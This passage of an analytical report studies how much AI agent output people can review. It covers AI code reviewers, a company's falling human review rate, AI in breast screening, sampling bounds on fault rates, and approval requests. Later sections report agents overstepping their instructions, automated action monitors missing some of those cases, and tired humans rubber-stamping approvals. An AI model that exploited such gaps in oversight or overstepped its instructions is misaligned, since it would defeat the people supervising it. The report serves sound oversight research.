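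*Omo* (2026), which presents agents' work as places in a virtual room, proposes a stricter test of such aids than measuring speed or preference. In the planned experiment, people will leave several small projects and return after a short break and again the next day. While they are away, an agent will have asked a question, made an incomplete fix or changed something unexpected. A return will count as correct only if the person can state the original goal, explain what has changed and give the agent a suitable next instruction. Researchers could test review in a similar way by planting one fault in code people had read before the interruption and another in code they hadn't, then counting how many they caught with and without a summary.

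## Whether automated review adds to human capacity

A summary can help the engineer resume a half-read pull request, but the engineer still has to examine the code. Automated review, in which software checks an output before or instead of a person, could take over part of that work. Suppose an AI reviewer cut each of the engineer's checks from 40 minutes to 20 without making it less thorough. The engineer could then examine all twelve of the day's pull requests instead of six. If the AI reviewer only found faults that the engineer would have missed, the code would improve, but the engineer would still have time to examine only six.

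Studies of software teams show that AI reviewers find many faults, but they don't show that these tools let each person review more work. The strongest evidence that automation can save reviewers' time comes from breast screening, where it replaced most second readings.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set no limits on the use of AI tools, so the conditions were unusually favourable.

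Active developers went from 21 pull requests a month each in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The order itself changed little at first. A developer's output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI, and kept rising as they used it more. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so they didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by software rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

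People also wrote fewer comments relative to the number of changes they approved. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved roughly twice as many changes without writing anything. The automated reviewers may have left people with less to point out, but the records don't show how carefully people read the changes they silently approved.

The percentages understate how much code was added without a human reading it. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. On the same scale, pull requests that received a human review with comments rose from about 39 to 65, roughly in line with the number of reviewers, while those that nobody reviewed rose from about 11 to 99.

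Automated review didn't clear the queue for human review either. Before volume increased, nine in ten pull requests that received human comments were finished within about 63 hours. That time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Average waits across the company fell because more changes skipped this queue, some through a new automatic approval system.

### Two readings of a steady revert rate

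Developers sometimes undo a faulty change with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests. Their share would probably have risen if the company had let many more bad changes through.

The simplest interpretation is that the company lost little. The automated reviewers may have caught enough of the faults, or the human reviews they replaced may never have caught many. The second explanation would fit Monperrus's view that people reviewing routine changes seldom find deep errors.

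He and colleagues also looked at what developers did after merging a pull request that the company had labelled as AI-written. Within a week, they opened a bug fix in the same repository 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. They also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, so they seem to have been more active in general rather than just repairing what they had merged.

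The other interpretation is that reverts are too weak a measure to show what the company lost. A developer reverts a change only after noticing a fault, and only if undoing the whole change seems better than patching it. Agents make patching easier. A silent defect may go unnoticed for months, and AI-written pull requests increased most steeply after November 2025, only a few months before the study ended.

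The number of failures can also grow while the failure rate falls. By April 2026, AI use had increased reverts per developer by an estimated factor of 1.4, while all pull requests had increased by a factor of 1.8. Bug fixes had increased by a factor of 2.6, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixed old faults or new ones because they didn't have the company's records of reported bugs.

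He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. A wave of obviously broken changes would probably have led to more reverts, but a gradual build-up of unnoticed faults would not. To find such a build-up, the company would have to check a random sample of the unreviewed changes.

### How many faults an AI reviewer finds

To measure what AI reviewers catch, Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had spotted the bug before the merge in half of them, and in the other half people had missed it and fixed it later. The AI reviewers examined each change without being told that it contained a bug.

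The best reviewer used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Its top five comments identified 79.6 per cent of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2 per cent of those they had missed, or 71.9 per cent overall. An earlier Anthropic model, released in February 2026, found 47.7 per cent. Each review with Claude Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost about $3.

Yang and colleagues calculate that a person and the AI together would catch 82.1 per cent of the bugs. The researchers chose the bugs so that people had caught half of them. The AI found 64.2 per cent of the other half, which adds 32.1 points. The calculation assumes that people would look just as hard with an AI reviewer as they did without one. If they left the checking to the AI, the total would fall to 71.9 per cent.

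People probably change how they review when they are given an automated review. Yang and colleagues describe a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews along with the code. The reviews shifted the developers' attention and helped them find more minor problems, but did not increase the number of serious problems they found, save them time or make them more confident.

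AI reviewers' scores fell by up to 25.5 per cent on another 800 pull requests from two large private codebases. Fewer of the bugs in these pull requests were visible in the changed lines, and more required knowledge of the rest of the project. The models' training data may also have included some of the open-source fixes, but it can't have included the private ones.

The AI reviewers also missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file. Engineers probably take longest to check these changes, so the AI reviewers are least reliable where they could save the most time.

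The test counts the bugs an AI reviewer found and ignores its false alarms, which also take up a human reviewer's time. With Claude Opus 5, a review contained about six comments and 1,200 words. The engineer with twelve pull requests would receive some 14,000 words a day, which would take an hour to read at 240 words a minute. That is a quarter of their four good hours, and it doesn't include checking whether the comments are right. By Simon's test, the AI reviewer reduces the engineer's load only if it saves more than that hour. Reading only the first three comments in each review would help, because they contained 89 per cent of the bugs that AI reviewers found.

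### More submissions and quicker decisions

An AI reviewer can also attract more work. GitHub, the largest site for open-source software, introduced one called Copilot Reviewer in February 2025. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) studied 689 maintainers (the people who decide which changes a project accepts) whose projects began using it, and compared them with maintainers who had not started using it.

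Maintainers with the AI reviewer handled about 10 per cent more pull requests, with 14 per cent more comments on each, or about 25 per cent more comments in total. Copilot presumably wrote some of these comments. Contributors submitted many more pull requests in the first month, perhaps because they expected quick feedback, but their submissions later fell below those in the comparison group. Submissions from automated accounts kept rising.

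Most of those accounts ran simple scripts for routine jobs, and few were AI agents, so the engineer's agents might have a different effect. Maintainers also weren't assigned the tool at random. If those who expected a busy period were more likely to adopt it, some of the extra work would have come anyway. Xu and colleagues compared changes over time, which removes lasting differences between maintainers but not temporary ones like an expected busy period.

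The extra pull requests may also have been worth having. But a reviewer who saves five minutes on each pull request gains no spare time if enough more arrive. The engineer can prevent this by not starting more agents, unless a manager sees the quicker reviews and asks for more output.

Decisions seem to come faster with AI reviewers. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects before and after the projects adopted AI reviewers. In projects that adopted them gradually, the time to a decision fell from 8.5 days per thousand lines of code to 6.0. In those that quickly adopted AI agents as reviewers, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. Projects that had relied heavily on an earlier generation of AI reviewers showed no significant change.

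Dividing the time by the number of lines could exaggerate the improvement, because decisions would appear to speed up if pull requests merely got longer. A 100-line pull request that waits one day counts as ten days per thousand lines, while a 200-line one with the same wait counts as five.

To assess quality, Zhong and colleagues looked for warning signs in the review process, such as a change of more than 500 lines or more than three rounds of revision. At least one sign appeared in 69 to 76 per cent of pull requests reviewed only by people, and in 78 to 94 per cent of those with an AI reviewer. Most of the difference came from one sign, the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. A project that has one AI reviewer check everything will almost always show this sign. The figures therefore don't show that reviewers caught fewer faults with AI, or suggest that they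 caught more.

When an agent began the review or several agents took part, the agents did the inspection in 75 to 95 per cent of pull requests, and a person then typically added one short comment. In one case, an agent summarised a bug fix and the human reviewer replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the fix. The reviewer's approval seems to have rested largely on the agent's summary.

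Many projects are still reluctant to accept changes that only software has reviewed. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 45 per cent of pull requests with comments only from automated reviewers and 68 per cent of those with comments only from people. The researchers also examined 98 unmerged pull requests that had only automated comments. In 60 per cent of these, no more than 30 per cent of the comments concerned an important problem, as judged partly by keywords. Unhelpful comments may have led people to abandon the changes, but maintainers may also have left some changes to automated reviewers because they had no interest in them.

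Most of these data come from 2025 and early 2026, before the large improvement that Yang and colleagues measured, so newer AI reviewers may save more time than those in the field studies. That improvement was in finding bugs, though, and nobody has yet shown that it shortened the time people need for a careful check.

### What reviewers find helpful

Newman and colleagues ran their survey in July and August 2026, so it covers more recent tools. Among respondents who rated how AI had affected their own reviewing, 78 per cent said it had improved the quality and 4 per cent said it had made it worse, while 68 per cent said they had become faster and 11 per cent slower. Yet respondents who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who had never used it.

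AI review could still help despite this correlation. Suppose that reviewers with ten hours of reviewing a week adopt it and save two hours, while those with five hours don't. The users would still have eight hours of work, compared with five for the others. They would report more overload in a survey, even though AI had cut their work by a fifth.

The interviews suggest something like this happened. One developer built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Team policy could also produce the correlation, because a manager who pushes everyone to use AI will probably get more AI-written code and more AI review. Since 82 per cent of respondents had used AI for review, there were also relatively few non-users to compare them with.

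The favourable ratings can't show whether automated review adds to human capacity either, since a reviewer who reads less also finishes sooner. Of those who answered questions about the problems of AI review, 46 per cent said they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI, and 54 per cent said the AI's comments missed important issues at least half the time. A company could learn more by giving an AI reviewer to randomly chosen teams first, then comparing how long reviews took and how many planted faults each team caught.

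Newman and colleagues also asked which changes to the way their organisations worked had helped reviewers most. The table shows some of the answers.

| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
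| Document unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Have managers encourage or reward review | 27% | 16% |
| Require changes to be ready before requesting review | 41% | 15% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 18% | 11% |
| Provide review training or sessions for sharing knowledge | 12% | 10% |

The ranking partly reflects how common each remedy was. Only 12 per cent of respondents had come across training or shared sessions, yet 10 per cent put them in their top two. Newman and colleagues also caution that people may find a remedy helpful even if it doesn't improve their reviews.

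The two most popular remedies require more work from authors. An author can use an AI reviewer for the check before submission, which respondents rated as the most helpful way to use one. The author deals with the AI's comments, so the reviewer receives a better change with less to read. In the engineer's case, the author is an agent, which could correct the problems and have the code reviewed again before the engineer sees it. This could save a lot of time, but the engineer would be left with the faults that the AI reviewer missed.

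### Breast screening with fewer second readings

Researchers have tested automated review much more rigorously in breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this system or to one in which AI helped decide how many radiologists should read their mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

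The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. The number of cancers found at screening, shown in the table, is from *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

| Result | AI support | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
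| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next one, or within two years of the last screening. They include cancers the radiologists missed and others that grew later. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without.

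The researchers decided in advance that AI support would be acceptable if they could rule out a 20 per cent increase in interval cancers. They observed a 12 per cent decrease, with a margin of error from a 35 per cent decrease to an 18 per cent increase. The trial therefore met its target, but it doesn't establish that AI support reduced interval cancers.

Meanwhile, the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 per cent. Nearly all of this came from removing second readings. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 per cent of examinations went to a single reader. For every 100 examinations, radiologists would therefore do 90 single readings and ten double ones, or 110 readings instead of 200. That is a 45 per cent reduction even if nobody reads any faster.

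In MASAI, a radiologist still looked at every woman's images. If the engineer is the only person who reviews each pull request, there is no second reading to remove. The software company let about a third of its pull requests through without human review, and MASAI didn't test anything comparable.

A trial in South Korea is closer to the engineer's situation, because only one radiologist normally reads each examination there. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, AI support raised the number of cancers found in the trial by 13.8 per cent without significantly changing how many women doctors called back for further tests. AI can therefore help a single radiologist find more cancers, but this result doesn't show that it lets them read more examinations.

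Finding more cancers also isn't necessarily better for patients. In MASAI, screening with AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The next round of screening would probably have found some of the other extra cancers, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many harmless cancers it detected.

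### Why screening is easier to automate

Someone reading screening examinations answers the same question about the same kind of image each time. Pull requests vary more. One may correct a spelling mistake and another may change how a business charges its customers, and whether a change is right depends on what people wanted. An AI reviewer that is good at checking one kind of change may therefore be poor at checking another.

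Medicine shows a similar contrast. Sánchez found that AI support improved doctors' performance in well-defined detection tasks, such as finding growths during a colonoscopy. But in the review's only randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, doctors with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the doctors who had it evidently did not benefit from much of what it could do. An engineer could similarly dismiss a correct comment from an AI reviewer.

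Doctors can also find out later whether a screening result was right. Further tests show whether a suspicious area is cancer, and following women for two years reveals many of the cancers that screening missed. The developers of the AI used in MASAI could train, validate and test it on more than 200,000 scans, according to The ASCO Post. A software company usually learns that an approved change was faulty only if the fault causes trouble and someone traces it to that change.

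Researchers can check whether a risk score is reliable if they know enough outcomes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The older version gave the highest score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Screening programmes can therefore direct second readings to the small group of examinations that contains most of these cancers.

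The score was much less useful for cancers that screening had not found. Only about 45 per cent of these interval cancers got the highest score, and the newer version did no better than the older. Some of them may not have been visible yet. But a risk score for code could have the same weakness, giving high scores to changes whose faults an engineer would notice anyway and low scores to changes with silent defects.

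Even when the task is uniform and the AI system is good, people may come to depend on it. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who routinely used AI in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they started using it. This fits the loss of skill that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi fear, although a single before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

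Software companies can collect better evidence on outcomes, even though they can't make their changes as uniform as mammograms. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers build a similar test from the bugs in their own code. An organisation could then see which kinds of fault its AI reviewer tends to miss and have people look for those. The test would still leave out any fault that nobody in the organisation had found.

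## What can be left unexamined

The engineer receives twelve pull requests a day and can examine six. An AI reviewer may catch some of the faults in the other six, but no person will look at them closely. The engineer will probably catch more faults by examining the six riskiest, but would learn more about the skipped requests by picking six at random.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share p of an agent's outputs contains a serious fault, and the engineer examines n outputs chosen at random. If the engineer never misses a fault in an output they examine, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. At a fault rate of 1 per cent, the engineer has a 37 per cent chance of finding no faults in 100 outputs, so finding none is weak evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent.

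The usual standard is to rule out any fault rate that would produce such a clean run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate left is the 95 per cent upper bound, which solves:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. A reviewer therefore needs 299 clean outputs to show that fewer than 1 per cent are faulty, and about 3,000 to show that fewer than 0.1 per cent are.

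Reviewers miss some faults. If a reviewer catches a share c of them, an examination exposes a fault with probability c × p, and the bound rises to about 3/(c × n). In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects. At that catch rate, the engineer would need about 770 apparently clean outputs instead of 299. The table shows how long this would take at six examinations a day.

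| Fault rate to rule out | Clean outputs needed, perfect reviewer | Working days | Clean outputs needed, 39% catch rate | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 | 76 | 13 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 | 767 | 128 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 | 7,680 | 1,280 |

Even the larger numbers may be too low, because people catch a smaller share of faults when faults are rare. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer is equally likely to catch every fault. If the engineer never thinks to test what happens when one class starts as another ends, they won't learn how often the agent gets that wrong, however many outputs pass their review.

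### Tolerable faults and severe ones

Sampling works well for faults that are common and do little harm. Suppose 5 per cent of an agent's pull requests contain a confusing error message. A random sample of 60 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, so an engineer who recognises the problem would probably find it within ten working days. They could then change the agent's instructions, which would also improve the pull requests that nobody examines. A few users would be confused in the meantime, but that is acceptable.

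Random sampling works badly for rare disasters. At twelve pull requests a day, the agents produce about 3,000 a year. Suppose three of these would delete customer records. An engineer who examined a random half, and caught every fault in it, would still let one or two of the three through on average. Showing that the rate was below 0.1 per cent would require examining about a year's entire output, and a rate just below that would still allow nearly three disasters a year. The company needs a safeguard that covers every change, such as denying the agents permission to delete records.

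### Faults that come in groups

The 3/n rule assumes that each output is a separate test of the agent. Suppose that 300 outputs come in 30 batches of ten, and an agent that misunderstands its instructions gets the whole batch wrong. The engineer then learns no more about the fault rate by examining all 300 than by examining one from each batch, and the upper bound is about 10 per cent, not 1. They would learn more by taking one output from each of many batches. If they found a fault, they would have good reason to check the rest of that batch.

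The faults of several agents aren't necessarily independent. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that copies of one model tend to share errors. Six agents running the same model may all misread the same ambiguous instruction.

A clean sample also goes out of date when the agent changes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for deciding how much of an agent's work people need to review, and requires a new evaluation after any material change to the agent, its tools or the kind of work it does. If a company changed its agent every 20 working days, one engineer could examine only 120 outputs from each version. Even with perfect checks, the engineer could not show that the fault rate was below about 2.5 per cent. Ten engineers who pooled their results could lower that limit to 0.25 per cent.

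### Choosing by risk

Suppose 1,000 changes contain ten serious faults, eight of them in the 200 changes that look riskiest. At a catch rate of 39 per cent, the engineer would catch about three faults by reviewing those 200. A random sample of 200 would include two of the ten faults on average, so the engineer would catch fewer than one.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, treats oversight as a problem of allocating scarce attention. In deciding whether an agent should stop and ask, Foster weighs the cost of interrupting a person against the risk of letting the agent act alone. The same reasoning gives a rough rule for review, which is that a check is worth its time if:

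p × c × D > t

Checking an output saves time on average when p × c × D is greater than t, where p is the chance that the output has a serious fault, c is the chance that the check would expose it, D is the hours of damage that catching it would prevent, and t is the length of the check in hours. For a 40-minute check that catches 80 per cent of serious faults, p has to exceed 4.2 per cent if a fault would cause 20 hours of damage, but only 0.42 per cent if it would cause 200. If those figures apply to an internal report and to billing code respectively, an engineer could skip checking a change to the report that has a 1 per cent chance of a serious fault, but should check a change to the billing code with the same chance.

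OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a policy of this kind for the company's own coding agent. Everyday low-risk actions go ahead, and higher-risk ones stop for review. Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they required extra human review for high-risk changes. The MASAI trial similarly used a risk score to decide which mammograms a second radiologist would read.

Risk-based selection depends on a person or software recognising the risk beforehand. In the example, two faults remain among the 800 changes that looked safe. A random check of that group could show that the ranking was badly wrong, but it would probably miss a fault rate this low. Reviewers would have to check 299 changes and find no faults to show that the group contained fewer than eight.

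### How much review a system needs

Chatrath and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, tested selection by the agent's own stated confidence. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a percentage for how confident it was. Verdicts above a chosen threshold would stand without review, and a clinician would review the others. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

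reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted verdicts) + (share reviewed × accuracy after review)

The researchers used half of the cases to choose a threshold for each system and the other half to test it. An arrangement qualified at a target of 76 per cent only if its results on the second half showed with 95 per cent confidence that its reliability was at least that high.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. But people had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5's confidence better distinguished its correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. When one of each was picked at random, Sonnet 5 was more confident in the correct verdict about 68 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. The published figures imply that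 about 84 per cent of Sonnet 5's unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with 78 per cent of GPT-5.4's. People could therefore leave more of Sonnet 5's verdicts unexamined and miss fewer errors.

The exact percentages are less informative than they look because some systems used only a few different confidence figures. This left the researchers with few thresholds to choose from, so they sometimes had to send far more cases to review than the target required. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five figures and met the target only when people reviewed every case. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 also landed well above the target, at an estimated 86 and 83 per cent reliability.

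No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90 per cent of reviewed cases would end up right, although the cases that a system is unsure about may also be harder for people. By their calculation, Sonnet 5's arrangement would still qualify if that figure were only 68 per cent, while GPT-5.4's would need about 81 per cent. The researchers also added a margin of five points when choosing thresholds, so a target of 85 per cent meant aiming for 90 per cent, the same figure they had assumed for review. This is why every system needed people to review more than 90 per cent of cases at that target.

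A target of 76 per cent allows nearly one case in four to be wrong, and by default the method gives trivial and fatal errors equal weight. An organisation can add a separate limit on severe failures, but it would still need a signal that identifies them, and an agent that has not detected its own mistake may report high confidence.

### How developers decide what to check

Developers rarely have a measured threshold for how much of an agent's work they can leave unexamined. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. How closely the developers reviewed an agent's work depended on what the work was for. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, because colleagues would rely on that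 developer to know how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype built only for a demonstration.

They also used shortcuts. Several checked the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some skimmed summaries or function names for anything odd. When the work involved a programming language or library they didn't know, they tended to trust the agent.

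The shortcuts save attention, but each misses some errors. Wang and colleagues had an AI model trace 95 failed runs by teams of agents back to the first error. That error began while an agent was making or revising a plan in 24 runs, and while an agent was carrying out a step in 34. Someone who read only the plan could have caught many of the first group but probably few of the second. Someone who relies on tests will miss silent defects, which by definition pass them. Developers who trust the agent on unfamiliar work check least where they are least able to notice a mistake, which is close to the opposite of choosing what to review by risk. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that it all "looked legit".

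The developers in these interviews mostly gave agents small tasks, so the results were easier to review and watching the agents work mattered less. Someone who hands over a day's work at a time may need other shortcuts.

Wu and colleagues' more recent survey also suggests that people don't reliably give the most attention to the greatest risks. For six of the seven kinds of action in the survey, developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved agents' actions without a close look more often than other developers did. Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported none. Knowing about a problem evidently wasn't enough to make these developers review actions carefully, though it may not have made them less careful.

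### Asking about everything

Approval requests are the opposite of sampling, because the agent asks a person about every action of a certain kind. Anthropic reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent accepted 93 per cent of these requests. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, gives a figure of 97 per cent.

A high approval rate doesn't show that people are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 per cent, and someone who approves everything without reading will approve 100 per cent. Still, at a 97 per cent approval rate, nearly all of these interruptions ended with the agent doing what it had proposed. When the agent presented a plan instead, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. They may have read plans more carefully, or the plans may have been wrong more often.

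Measuring how often people notice dangerous requests requires planting some. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one of each tester's approval requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose, so people may do better at work. But if they caught dangerous requests at the same rate, they would need to review about 2,200 requests without spotting a dangerous one before they could conclude that fewer than one in 100 was dangerous.

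Anthropic ran the study before replacing these requests with an automated check by default. The check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and the testers had rejected six of the 116 it allowed. Wang and colleagues point out that the value of a second check depends on how many of the first check's misses it catches. Here, adding a person's approval to the automated check would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0 to only 89.6 per cent.

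Reading a request more carefully doesn't always help, because it may not contain the information a person needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports, found 31 that involved uninformative approval requests. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Automated checks can greatly reduce the number of questions a person has to answer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking. The other 720 would have needed a person's approval, which at ten seconds each would take two hours, half of the engineer's daily attention budget. An automated reviewer approved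 713 and refused seven. After these refusals, the agent found a safer method in four cases and asked the user in three. The engineer could spend ten minutes on each of the three questions and still save an hour and a half.

Neither the automated reviewer's approval rate of about 99 per cent nor a person's 97 per cent is proof of good judgement. In tests, the automated reviewer caught 90 per cent of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Anthropic's check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, although that test was older and much smaller than the one with paid testers. Anthropic says the check is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

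People could also write rules in advance about what an agent may do. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Salerno, Gao and colleagues report in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that the participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either automated review or approving each action separately. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far at the time. Salerno and colleagues also interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and they warn against software that treats repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since someone who has said yes 50 times may only be tired of being asked.

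## Estimating how many outputs one person can examine

The engineer's six pull requests a day come from dividing four hours by 40 minutes, which leaves out the time lost to interruptions. A fuller estimate needs five inputs:

N = H / (t × (1 + λ × (d + r)))

Suppose a person has H minutes a day for review and can examine N outputs in that time. A meaningful examination takes t minutes without interruption. The reviewer is interrupted λ times per minute of review, and each interruption takes d minutes to deal with and another r minutes to recover from (the reorientation time). Examining one output therefore involves λ × t interruptions on average, each adding d + r minutes.

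Suppose a reviewer has 360 minutes and each output takes ten. With no interruptions, they can examine 36 outputs. Now suppose someone interrupts them once in every 12 minutes of review, and each interruption takes 2.4 minutes. If they need one minute to recover each time, an output takes 12.8 minutes on average and they can examine about 28. If they need ten minutes to recover, an output takes 20.3 minutes on average and they can examine about 18.

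These inputs are only illustrative, because they come from different kinds of work. The rate and length of the interruptions come from radiologists in a hospital. Ten minutes per output is close to the average time that people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment spent on short coding tasks when they dealt with the silent defect. One minute of recovery is within the range for radiologists after a phone call. Ten minutes of recovery is the low end of a popular estimate for programmers, which probably includes some useful work.

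The table adds two cases. In one, the reviewer sets aside six hours but can work at full quality for only four. In the other, the engineer has four good hours and needs 40 minutes for each pull request.

| Time needed to recover | 6 hours, 10-minute checks | 4 hours, 10-minute checks | 4 hours, 40-minute checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| 1 minute | 28 | 19 | 4.7 |
| 10 minutes | 18 | 12 | 3.0 |

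A reviewer can keep approving outputs after the four good hours, but those approvals shouldn't count towards N. Reviewers probably lose more hours to other work than to tiredness, since food inspectors and radiologists seem to get worse only slowly. According to Monperrus, developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, which in an eight-hour day is enough for five to seven ten-minute checks. An engineer with six hours for review could do 36 such checks, or 25 if they had to keep 30 per cent of that time free to notice agents in trouble.

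### Which inputs matter most

The estimate is most sensitive to H and t. Halving t, the time per output, doubles N regardless of interruptions, but only if the person can still examine each output meaningfully in that time.

How much interruptions reduce the total depends on the recovery time, r. Eliminating every interruption would raise the total by 28 per cent if recovery takes one minute and double it if recovery takes ten. With a ten-minute recovery, halving the number of interruptions would raise the total from 18 to 24, while halving the recovery time would raise it to 22, because the reviewer would still have to deal with every interruption. Having a colleague take half the calls would therefore help slightly more than a memory aid that halved recovery time.

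The formula also assumes that nobody interrupts the reviewer during an interruption or the recovery from it. In practice the phone can ring at any time, and the radiologists' rate was measured over all elapsed time, including those periods. At that rate, the reviewer is interrupted 30 times in six hours. If each interruption takes 3.4 minutes, including recovery, the reviewer has time for 26 outputs, close to the formula's 28. If each takes 12.4 minutes, the interruptions fill more than six hours and leave no time for review. Radiologists do finish their cases, so they can't usually need ten minutes to recover.

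### How much a faster way of reading can add

Part of the time spent on an output isn't spent reading it. The reviewer has to open it, find out what its author was supposed to do, and record a decision. Suppose this takes a fixed s minutes on top of the t minutes of reading, and a tool makes the reading k times as fast. The number of outputs the reviewer can examine then rises by a factor of:

gain = (t + s) / (t/k + s)

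Even if reading took no time, the gain could not exceed (t + s)/s, or 1 + t/s. This is Amdahl's law again, with the fixed minutes, s, as the part that nobody can speed up.

If t is ten minutes and s is five, a tool that halves the reading time cuts the total from 15 minutes to ten, so the reviewer can examine 1.5 times as many outputs. In six hours without interruptions, that is 36 outputs instead of 24. Reducing the reading time further could at most triple the original number, to 72. Interruptions would lower all of these counts by the same proportion, so they don't change the relative gain.

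A tool can also fall well short of the limit if it gives the reviewer something new to read. The AI reviews that Yang and colleagues tested were about 1,200 words long, or five minutes of reading. If such a review halved the ten minutes needed for the code, reading it would take up the five minutes saved, and the reviewer would still spend 15 minutes on each output.

The limit no longer holds if the tool also reduces s, as Superset's briefings are meant to do. If a briefing cut the fixed time from five minutes to one and halved the reading time, each output would take six minutes, and the reviewer could examine 2.5 times as many.

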